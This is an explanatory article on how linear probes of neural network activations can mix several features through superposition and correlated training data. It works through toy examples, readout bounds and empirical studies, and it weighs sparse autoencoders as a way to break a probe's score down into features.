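# Sparse autoencoders as a remedy for mixed features in probing studies

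## What a probe measures and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts. One proposed use is to repair probing studies, in which a researcher fits a simple classifier to a network's internal activity to find out whether it carries information about some property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a text is in French. The classifier's score can also depend on properties other than the one it is meant to detect. Sparse autoencoders might separate those properties, but whether they do is disputed.

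### Activations, the residual stream and features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers, the activation h, for each token at each layer. Researchers often take h from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a sum. The stream starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer computes its output from a linear projection of the stream and adds that output back in. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them work on each token separately, through units called neurons.

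The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special role, because rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions than in single coordinates.

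The field has no settled definition of a feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a working definition, an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. For probing, it helps to count only properties that the network represents. A feature then has a value f_i on each token. If the network represents the feature linearly, it also has a direction a_i in activation space, and the activation contains f_i times a_i. In word embeddings, for example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The feature's value may be a very complicated function of the text, because only the step from that value to the activation has to be linear. The linear representation hypothesis is that most features work this way. It has a good deal of evidence behind it, though some cases are contested.

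### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a weight vector w. Its score on an activation h is the dot product w·h (multiply matching entries and add them up), and the researcher predicts that a property is present when the score passes a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison holds because the probe trains on the network's activations without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

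To probe a language model, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model on them, and saves h at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the sentence. The most common way to fit w is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability with the logistic function and adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. Accuracy is the simplest measure, but Gurnee and colleagues prefer the F1 score when positive examples are rare. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the probe finds).

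A second way to get w needs no optimisation at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations over true statements, average them again over false ones, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the two means are (1.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.8), the probe is their difference, (1, 0). When the test data resemble the training data, the probe works better if it is multiplied by the inverse of C, the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which gives w = C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). This correction tilts the probe away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, and it amounts to linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark found that, on the LLaMA-2 language models with statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", the difference of means carried over to new datasets about as well as other probes. Shifting activations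 along its direction also affected the model's answers more than shifting them along the other probes' directions. Both kinds of probe are still in use, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) runs them alongside support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between the classes, and a small nonlinear network.

### More features than dimensions

If every feature is linear, the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

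h = Σ f_i a_i

The directions can all be at right angles to one another if there are no more features than dimensions. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it means that some of the directions must overlap.

Suppose there are two dimensions and three features, with directions a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0.6, 0.8) and a3 = (0, 1). The first and third are orthogonal, but a2 has a dot product of 0.6 with a1 and 0.8 with a3. If the values are never negative and only one feature is active at a time, h lies on one of three rays from the origin, and anyone who knows the rays can tell which feature is active and how strongly. If several features can be active at once, this is no longer always possible. For example, a2 at strength 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and so does a1 at 0.6 together with a3 at 0.8, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature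 Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires two things in its formal definition. Each feature's direction must overlap with some other's, and a single decoder must still be able to recover all the values to within a stated tolerance. The decoder need not be linear, and a nonlinear one sometimes succeeds where a linear one fails.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes it easier to pack in many features. The number of directions that can be nearly orthogonal, with pairwise dot products below some small bound, grows exponentially with the dimension. If few features are active on any one token, the overlaps are few and their sum usually stays small.

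Superposition is one possible explanation for something researchers observe directly, which is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are common. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203. The post's main point is that polysemanticity can also have causes other than superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example of polysemanticity without superposition. If two features lie on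 the two axes of a plane, one per neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model's prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the second arrangement. A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, so overlap between feature directions harms it, but a mere rotation of those directions relative to the neurons does not.

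### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to give the first clear demonstration that networks can learn such an arrangement in training. They generated lists of artificial features, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network compressed each list x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then computed an approximation of x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the feature directions, so the experimenters could inspect them directly.

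With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones at overlapping angles, and five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored extra features. The arrangement changed in jumps as sparsity increased. In a larger run, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network used antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, with two features sharing one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

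Shi and colleagues work through the arithmetic for one such pair, which shows why sparsity determines whether sharing a dimension reduces error. Two features are each present (value 1) with probability p, independently, and there is one dimension to hold them. Storing only the first gives an expected squared error of p, because the second is always read as 0. Storing both, as h = f1 − f2, gives no error unless both are present at once. They then cancel and are both read as 0, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

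Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their features were mostly independent, and in that setting overlap is noise to keep small. Prieto and colleagues later trained the same kind of network on which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text, where the features are correlated as they are in real language. Under tight compression, or with the usual penalty on large weights, the network placed related words close together, because the presence of "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle. In such a network, the features that overlap most with a given feature tend to be related to it, which makes that feature harder to read separately.

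### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to reverse the toy network's task. Given only a large collection of unlabeled activations, it has to find a set of directions and, for each activation, the few values that rebuild it. The problem generally has no unique answer because there are more unknowns than numbers in h. The assumption that only a few features are active at once makes it worth trying. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled the method up to GPT-4. The computation has four steps.

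1. **Encode.** Subtract a learned offset b_pre from h and multiply by a matrix W_enc with one row per unit. The units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than h has dimensions.
2. **Silence most latents.** The original design adds a learned bias to each latent and applies ReLU, so that any latent below its threshold goes to zero: z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc). The TopK design keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
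3. **Decode.** Each latent has a decoder direction d_i of length 1. The rebuilt activation is ĥ = b_pre + Σ z_i d_i. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary.
4. **Compare.** The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ, and training reduces its squared length, averaged over the collection. The ReLU design adds a sparsity penalty, giving the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|, where λ sets the price of activity. TopK needs no penalty, since k fixes the number of active latents.

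Suppose an SAE has three latents whose decoder directions equal a1, a2 and a3 from the example above. Its encoder rows are the same three vectors, its offset is zero, and the input is h = (1.3, 1.5).

| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | TopK, k = 1 | ReLU, bias −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK the rebuilt activation is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). The error is (0.11, −0.08), with a squared length of about 0.02. With ReLU the same latent stays active, but the bias that keeps its neighbours at zero also cuts its value to 0.38, so the rebuilt vector is much too short. Training can correct most of this by lengthening the encoder row, but not all of it, because the penalty on Σ|z_i| favours smaller values even for a latent that should be active. Gao and colleagues give this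 shrinkage as one reason for preferring TopK.

The same input can also be written exactly as 1.3 a1 + 1.5 a3, but that takes two active latents where the TopK version used one. An SAE limited to one latent per token will activate a2 even if the network in fact represented features a1 and a3.

Three numbers describe a finished SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the standard SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for its Gemma 2 models, and puts their L0 close to 100. (A newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).)

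Dictionary width is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues reached 16 million. Researchers choose the width, so a dictionary of 16 million latents is not evidence of 16 million features. Some latents never activate after training. In one SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents did.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation, h̄:

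explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The same Claude SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. Training aims for high explained variance and a low L0, but achieving both doesn't guarantee a useful SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation, yet it would reveal no structure.

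Researchers use a probe to find a direction for a property they have already named. They train an SAE without specifying any properties and name its latents afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each one is active. This makes SAEs seem a natural complement to probes, and there are several ways to combine the two.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score on held-out data shows only that h helps to predict the label. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before any training, the random weights of its early layers reduced the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Shi and colleagues report a similar result in chess, where probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 for castling rights. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the look of the transcript, and a probe can pick those up without any representation of the board.

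In a trained network, a probe may succeed by detecting a feature other than the intended one. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If it is trained on the names of people, some of them politicians, it cannot distinguish the model's feature for politicians from a broader one for anything political. If the negative examples are random words instead, a feature for people in general would do nearly as well. Truth probes have the same problem. In the city statements of Marks and Tegmark, whether a statement is true correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to it, so a probe that detected likely text would pass for a truth probe on that dataset. It would no longer pass if the word "not" were inserted into the statements, because the correlation then becomes −0.63.

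The score w·h is a single total. Every active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to w raises or lowers it, and the total does not show how much each feature contributed. A researcher who reports a probe for truth or deception therefore still has to find out which features produced the prediction.

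## How a linear probe comes to mix several features

A probe's score splits into one term for each feature, because the score is a dot product and the activation is a sum. Write h = Σ f_i a_i + ξ, where ξ is noise, meaning everything in the activation that the listed features don't account for. If feature 1 is the target, then

w·h = (w·a1) f1 + Σ_{j≠1} (w·a_j) f_j + w·ξ

The probe's score has three terms. The first is the signal. The second is cross-talk, which comes from other features whose directions are not orthogonal to the probe. The third is the noise that the probe picks up. Shi and colleagues divide the score in the same way.

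Each feature j adds its value f_j, multiplied by a weight w·a_j, to the probe's output. A positive weight can produce a false alarm, and a negative one can hide the target when both features are active. The weight depends on the probe w and the feature's direction a_j, not on the target's direction a_1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. Two probes still recover both values exactly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Overlap between feature directions therefore does no harm as long as the probe can be orthogonal to the unwanted ones and still detect the target.

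Contamination is any dependence of a probe's score on features other than the target. It can arise from the geometry of the feature directions, because if they are crowded enough, no probe is orthogonal to all the unwanted ones. It can also arise from the training data. If another feature tends to occur together with the target, fitting can give that feature weight even when its direction is orthogonal to the target's.

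### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose the directions are again a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0.6, 0.8) and a3 = (0, 1), and the target is feature 1. The obvious probe is w = a1, which gives feature 2 a weight of 0.6 and feature 3 a weight of 0. If only feature 2 is active, at value 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the score is 1.2. If only feature 1 is active, at value 1, the score is 1. Any threshold low enough to detect feature 1 in the second case therefore also gives a false positive in the first.

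Changing the probe to (1, −0.75) removes the effect of feature 2 on the score, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and keeps the weight on feature 1 at 1. But the new vector has length 1.25, so noise that is equally large in all directions has 1.25 times the effect on the score. The weight on feature 3, which was 0 in the first probe, is now −0.75. When features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, the score drops to 0.25.

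No linear probe can respond to feature 1 without also responding to feature 2 or feature 3. To avoid both, it would have to be orthogonal to a2 and a3, but these span the plane, so only the zero vector qualifies. If the three feature values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, least squares gives the probe (0.82, −0.24), which explains 82 percent of the variance in f1 when fitted with a constant term.

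| Probe | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| (0.82, −0.24) | 0.82 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.85 |

Rearranging the directions would not remove the loss. Shi and colleagues show that, for m uncorrelated features of equal variance in n dimensions, linear readouts leave at least m − n features' worth of variance unexplained in total, even without noise. Here the unexplained variance adds up to one feature's worth, made up of 18 percent of the variance of feature 1, 50 percent of that of feature 2 and 32 percent of that of feature 3.

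The fitting method determines which of these probes a researcher gets. Suppose features 2 and 3 are each equally common in both classes. The difference of means is then proportional to a1, so the probe keeps its unwanted weight on feature 2. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, like the covariance correction, instead tilts the probe away from a non-orthogonal feature that varies in the training data. If feature 2 varies, feature 3 never occurs and there is little noise, the covariance correction tilts the probe nearly to (1, −0.75). That probe will show little sign of mixing on held-out data from the same source, but when feature 3 does appear, it will enter the score with a weight of about −0.75.

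The tilt also means that a good detector's weight vector may be a poor estimate of the feature's direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between a feature's direction and the normal of the boundary that separates the classes. Marks and Tegmark found this difference when they shifted the activations of false statements along each probe's direction. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, with probes trained on the city statements, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

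### Features that occur together

The second cause needs no overlap between feature directions. The difference of means can be written in terms of the features as

w = Σ Δ_j a_j

where Δ_j is the average of f_j over the positive examples minus its average over the negative ones. Any feature that is more common in one class gets into the probe. Suppose feature 1 is active at value 1 in all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Feature 3, whose direction is orthogonal to a1, is active at value 1 in 80 percent of the positives and 20 percent of the negatives, and feature 2 is absent. Then w = a1 + 0.6 a3 = (1, 0.6), and feature 3 alone at value 2 scores 1.2. That is exactly the score that feature 2 got from the probe a1 through overlap.

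The scores look the same, but the remedies differ. Here the researcher can rebalance the data so that feature 3 is equally common in both classes, which makes Δ_3 zero. Rebalancing does not change the overlap between a1 and a2. Marks and Tegmark in effect rebalanced their data when they trained probes on statements together with their opposites. The word "not" can reverse a feature's correlation with truth, as it does for likely text, so the correlations in the two halves of the data partly cancel. Adding the opposites improved the probes' average accuracy on other datasets.

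Logistic regression can pick up a second feature even when the target feature predicts every label by itself. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this for max-margin probes, which keep the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible. Logistic regression converges to the same solution on perfectly separable data if it is trained for long enough. For example, a dataset might have the target feature as its first coordinate and another feature as its second, with positive examples at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and negative ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate gives every label, but a probe that uses only that coordinate leaves the nearest examples at distance 1 from the boundary. Equal weights on both coordinates increase that distance to 1.41, the maximum, so the max-margin probe weights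 the two features equally.

The max-margin probe uses the second feature because that feature agrees with the label on the two hardest examples, even though it is uncorrelated with the label across all four. The difference of means for the same data is (4, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. Both methods have weaknesses, since the difference of means is sensitive to average differences between the classes and a max-margin probe is sensitive to anything that helps with the examples nearest the boundary.

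Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined how far this mixing goes in ResNet-50, an image model. They trained standard probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. For each object, say a horse, they then collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary negatives. Although the second probe's training images contained no horses, such probes averaged 74 percent accuracy when tested on the real objects, compared with 81 percent for the standard probes and 50 percent for guessing.

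The two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity comes from the selection, because every false positive had already scored high on the first probe. Selection doesn't explain the 74 percent as easily. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute it to things that often appear with the object, but overlapping directions could produce the same false positives, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

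In a trained network the two causes may well occur together. The toy networks of Prieto and colleagues gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, and there the cross-talk helped. If the covariance matrix of the feature values has no higher rank than the number of dimensions, a linear readout can recover every value exactly, however many features there are. If feature 2 always takes the same value as feature 1 in the three-direction example, the probe (0.625, 0) reads f1 perfectly, with 0.625 of each unit coming from a1 and 0.375 from a2. But when the features no longer match, the same probe gives 0.625 for feature 1 alone at value 1 and 0.75 for feature 2 alone at value 2. Prieto and colleagues note that cross-talk stops matching the signal when test data have different correlations, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports probes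 failing on new combinations of features.

### How many features a linear readout can separate

Some of these failures occur because the readout is linear. The smallest case in Shi and colleagues' analysis is the antipodal pair h = f1 − f2 from the toy models. A readout with a ReLU estimates f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). Its R², the share of a feature's variance that it explains, is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is again the probability that each feature is active. This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear readout has an R² of 1/2 at every p, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature.

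A probe does much better when it only has to classify. With a threshold of 0.5 on h, it detects feature 1 correctly unless both features are active, which at p = 0.05 happens on one token in 400. A feature can therefore be present even when a linear readout of it has a poor R², and accurate classification doesn't show that the probe's score tracks the feature's value.

For larger numbers of features, this becomes a problem in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Elhage and colleagues noted the connection. Garg and colleagues use it to separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that a network represents features linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them. They consider m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them active at once, in n dimensions. A linear readout has one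 fixed probe per feature, and it has to get every value right to within a tolerance ε, for every combination of k active features. Up to constants that depend on ε:

- k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout.
- (k² / log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary for a linear readout.
- k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for nonlinear recovery.

For a fixed number k of features active at once, the number of features that a linear readout can handle grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Raising k requires many more dimensions than adding features does, since the number needed grows nearly quadratically with k for a linear readout and only linearly for a nonlinear one.

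The first bound follows from choosing directions at random. With about (k/ε)² log m dimensions, every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, so the cross-talk from k active features stays below ε. The lower bound uses a table of the weights that each probe gives to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank cannot exceed n. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that the off-diagonal entries of such a table cannot all be small if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply that result to every sufficiently large subset of the features to show that, if n is too small, some probe gives at least 2k unwanted features weights larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of those weights have the same sign, so an input that activates k features with same-sign weights makes the probe's score wrong by more than ε.

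The standard nonlinear method finds the set of feature values that would produce the observed activation and has the smallest sum of absolute values. It solves this problem separately for each activation. Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear probe is no substitute, because Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order even for on-off features that the probe only has to classify. The ReLU helped in the one-dimensional case because errors on rare combinations added little to the average error, whereas this bound applies to probes that must be correct on every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, concludes that the same limit applies to a standard SAE encoder, which is also a linear map followed by a simple function such as ReLU.

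For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear recovery needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery 920. A typical transformer's 4,096 dimensions lie in between. They put these numbers into the formulas and set the unknown constants to one, so the results give a rough idea of the gap at best. The example also falls outside the range of Garg and colleagues' lower bound for reading values. Their theorem would require a tolerance above 2.2 here, but a readout that always returned zero would be within 1 of every value.

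More importantly, the bound is about reading every feature at once, on every combination, while a probing study usually trains one probe and tests it on typical data. Vompa gives a result closer to that case. If the feature directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover all the values with high probability. The constants are explicit, so we can redo the illustration. In 4,096 dimensions with 100 active features, the cross-talk on any one probe has at most a 1.2 percent chance of exceeding 0.5. Guaranteeing with 99 percent probability that none of the million probes has an error that large takes about 15,300 dimensions.

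A single probe can still raise more false alarms than correct detections when its target feature is rare. With 100 of a million features active on each token, the average feature is active on one token in 10,000. If all active features have value 1, the cross-talk on a probe has a standard deviation of about √(100/4096), or 0.16. If we treat the cross-talk as normally distributed, as Vompa does for numerical estimates, it exceeds 0.5 on about seven tokens in 10,000. A probe for an average feature, with its threshold at 0.5, would then raise about seven false alarms for every correct detection on ordinary text. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the same probe would be more than 99.9 percent accurate.

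The estimate also assumes that feature directions are random, which Vompa acknowledges is not guaranteed in a real language model. If related features overlap more than random ones and tend to be active together, as in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, the cross-talk between them will be larger than estimated.

### Accurate probes on random features

The discussion so far has assumed that the target has a direction of its own, but an accurate probe doesn't establish this. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known result about random feature maps, which are fixed functions with randomly chosen weights. With enough of them, some weighted sum approximates almost any smooth property of the input. A probe can therefore succeed by combining many unrelated directions, much as Alain and Bengio's probes gained accuracy from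 the random weights of an untrained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with a representation in which the properties of interest, which they call factors, account for most of the variance. They propose three tests to tell the two apart:

- **Reverse predictivity** runs the probe backwards. It measures how much of the variance of the activations a linear function of the factors explains.
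- **Spectral concentration** looks at the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It measures how well the factors predict these components after rescaling them to equal variance.
- **Out-of-distribution generalization** measures how well a probe trained under one condition works under another, such as a different drawing style.

In a simulation, two factors were drawn at random from a square, passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed to a small ReLU network. When the network was untrained, a linear probe on its output recovered the factors with an R² of about 1 once the network was around 100 units wide, but reverse predictivity stayed near 0.2. Networks of the same kind were also trained to report the factors. At a width of 1,024, their reverse predictivity was 0.99 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without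 it, while the linear probe had an R² of 1.000 in both cases. The third test was less useful because, at large widths, the untrained network generalized almost as well as the trained ones.

Trained vision models fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues made drawings of people and animals, each described by 12 position coordinates, and probed DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels. The probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but reverse predictivity was only 0.18. It was 0.02 in an untrained copy of the model, so training did make a difference. When the researchers trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another, using activations averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the probes' R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse predictivity fell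 from 0.26 to 0.17. Probes can evidently become more accurate while the factors they recover take up a smaller share of the representation.

The advantage over untrained models did not hold on every dataset. On two standard image benchmarks, dSprites and MPI3D, the pretrained model's probes were more accurate than its untrained copy's, but its reverse predictivity was lower. The result for photographs of faces was closer to the result for the drawings. Kutluozen and colleagues also point out that low scores do not always indicate a problem, because tests based on variance underrate features that are rare or in superposition. A truth feature that shares its dimensions with thousands of others would have low reverse predictivity even if a probe could read it cleanly.

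## The case for sparse autoencoders as the remedy

To find out which features produced a probe's score, a researcher has to decompose the activation, which an SAE does without labels. Its advocates argue that if each latent stands for a single feature, the probe's evidence can be listed latent by latent. The researcher can then read the texts on which each latent is active and exclude the latents unrelated to the property in question. The list can also reveal an unwanted feature that nobody had thought of, whereas rebalancing the training data requires knowing the feature beforehand.

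The case for sparse autoencoders rests on letting researchers identify, interpret and test latents one at a time, rather than on higher accuracy. A probe trained on raw activations should usually predict better than any single latent, because it can use every dimension and has labels to guide it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes this tradeoff. A linear probe predicted errors in a reconstructed angle with an AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for that task.

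The remedy works only if latents are purer than the units they replace, and some evidence suggests they are. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random latents 52.8. Among the units with the largest estimated effect on a classifier of professions, neurons averaged 36.0 and latents 81.5.

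Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared Gemma-2-2B's own units with SAE latents without using human raters. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38 percent of the model's own units in these sets were common to all four, against 18 percent of the latents in an SAE with 16,000 latents and fewer still in one with 65,000. But the model's own units here were single coordinates of a layer's activation, which have no special role in the residual stream, so they are an easy baseline to beat. The latents common to all four sets are also hardly specific to one part of speech.

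### Training a probe on a few latents

The most direct way to use an SAE is to train the probe on its latents from the start:

1. Run the model on labelled texts and pass the activations through the SAE's encoder.
2. Combine each latent's values over the tokens of a text, for example by taking the value at the last token or the maximum over all tokens.
3. Rank the latents by how much their average values differ between the two classes, and keep the top k.
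4. Fit a logistic regression to those k values, then read the texts on which each of the k latents is most active.

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights can replace the third step, because it drives most of them to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues developed this kind of probing on neurons in 2023. They looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that one neuron was enough to detect some features. In the smallest model, setting a single neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 percent.

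Compound words such as "social security" were harder. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the compound and hardly at all on either word in other combinations, but on a wider sample of text the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Three such neurons each had different unrelated triggers, so their sum still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. If an SAE has one latent for the compound, a researcher can read that latent instead of summing three polysemantic neurons.

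Gurnee and colleagues also describe two difficulties that carry over from neurons to latents. First, when several units predict a property much better than one, the property may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of other properties. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one unit for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Second, a probe restricted to k units leaves out any that are redundant on the training data, so its list of units can be accurate but incomplete.

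In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same approach with SAE latents. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They used activations from the middle layer of two models, one of them Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. On most tests, the classifiers on latents did about as well as those on raw activations. The clearest difference was on a test set that the researchers had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters). The classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This result comes from a single dataset, and the researchers asked readers to treat the whole study like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

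Inspecting the classifier revealed a latent that fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. Its large negative weight pushed the classifier toward "harmless". The latent was active in 10 to 15 percent of the examples in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those examples were harmless. So the classifier had learned a spurious correlation created by how the training prompts were generated.

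When the researchers set this latent to zero and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. The synthetic test sets contained the same accidental correlation, so the drop doesn't show that the deletion was a mistake. Ordinary test scores can fall because contamination has been removed.

### Splitting the score of an existing probe

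Often the probe already exists, and the researcher wants to know what its score consists of. The SAE gives h = b_pre + Σ z_i d_i + e. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

w·h = w·b_pre + Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·e

The first term is a constant. Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution, which is its value on this token multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe. The last term is the part of the score that the SAE's latents don't account for.

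In the earlier three-direction example, let the probe be w = a1 = (1, 0) and let the SAE allow one active latent per token. For h = (1.3, 1.5), latent 2 has an activation of 1.98. It contributes 1.98 × 0.6 = 1.19 to the probe's score of 1.30, and the reconstruction error contributes the other 0.11. A researcher would conclude that the probe was responding almost entirely to feature 2. But if the network had represented feature 1 at 1.3 and feature 3 at 1.5, the entire score would actually come from feature 1.

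Both decompositions are exact, but the equation holds for any dictionary, even a random one, because e contains whatever the latents miss. Whether its terms mean anything depends on whether the latents match the network's features.

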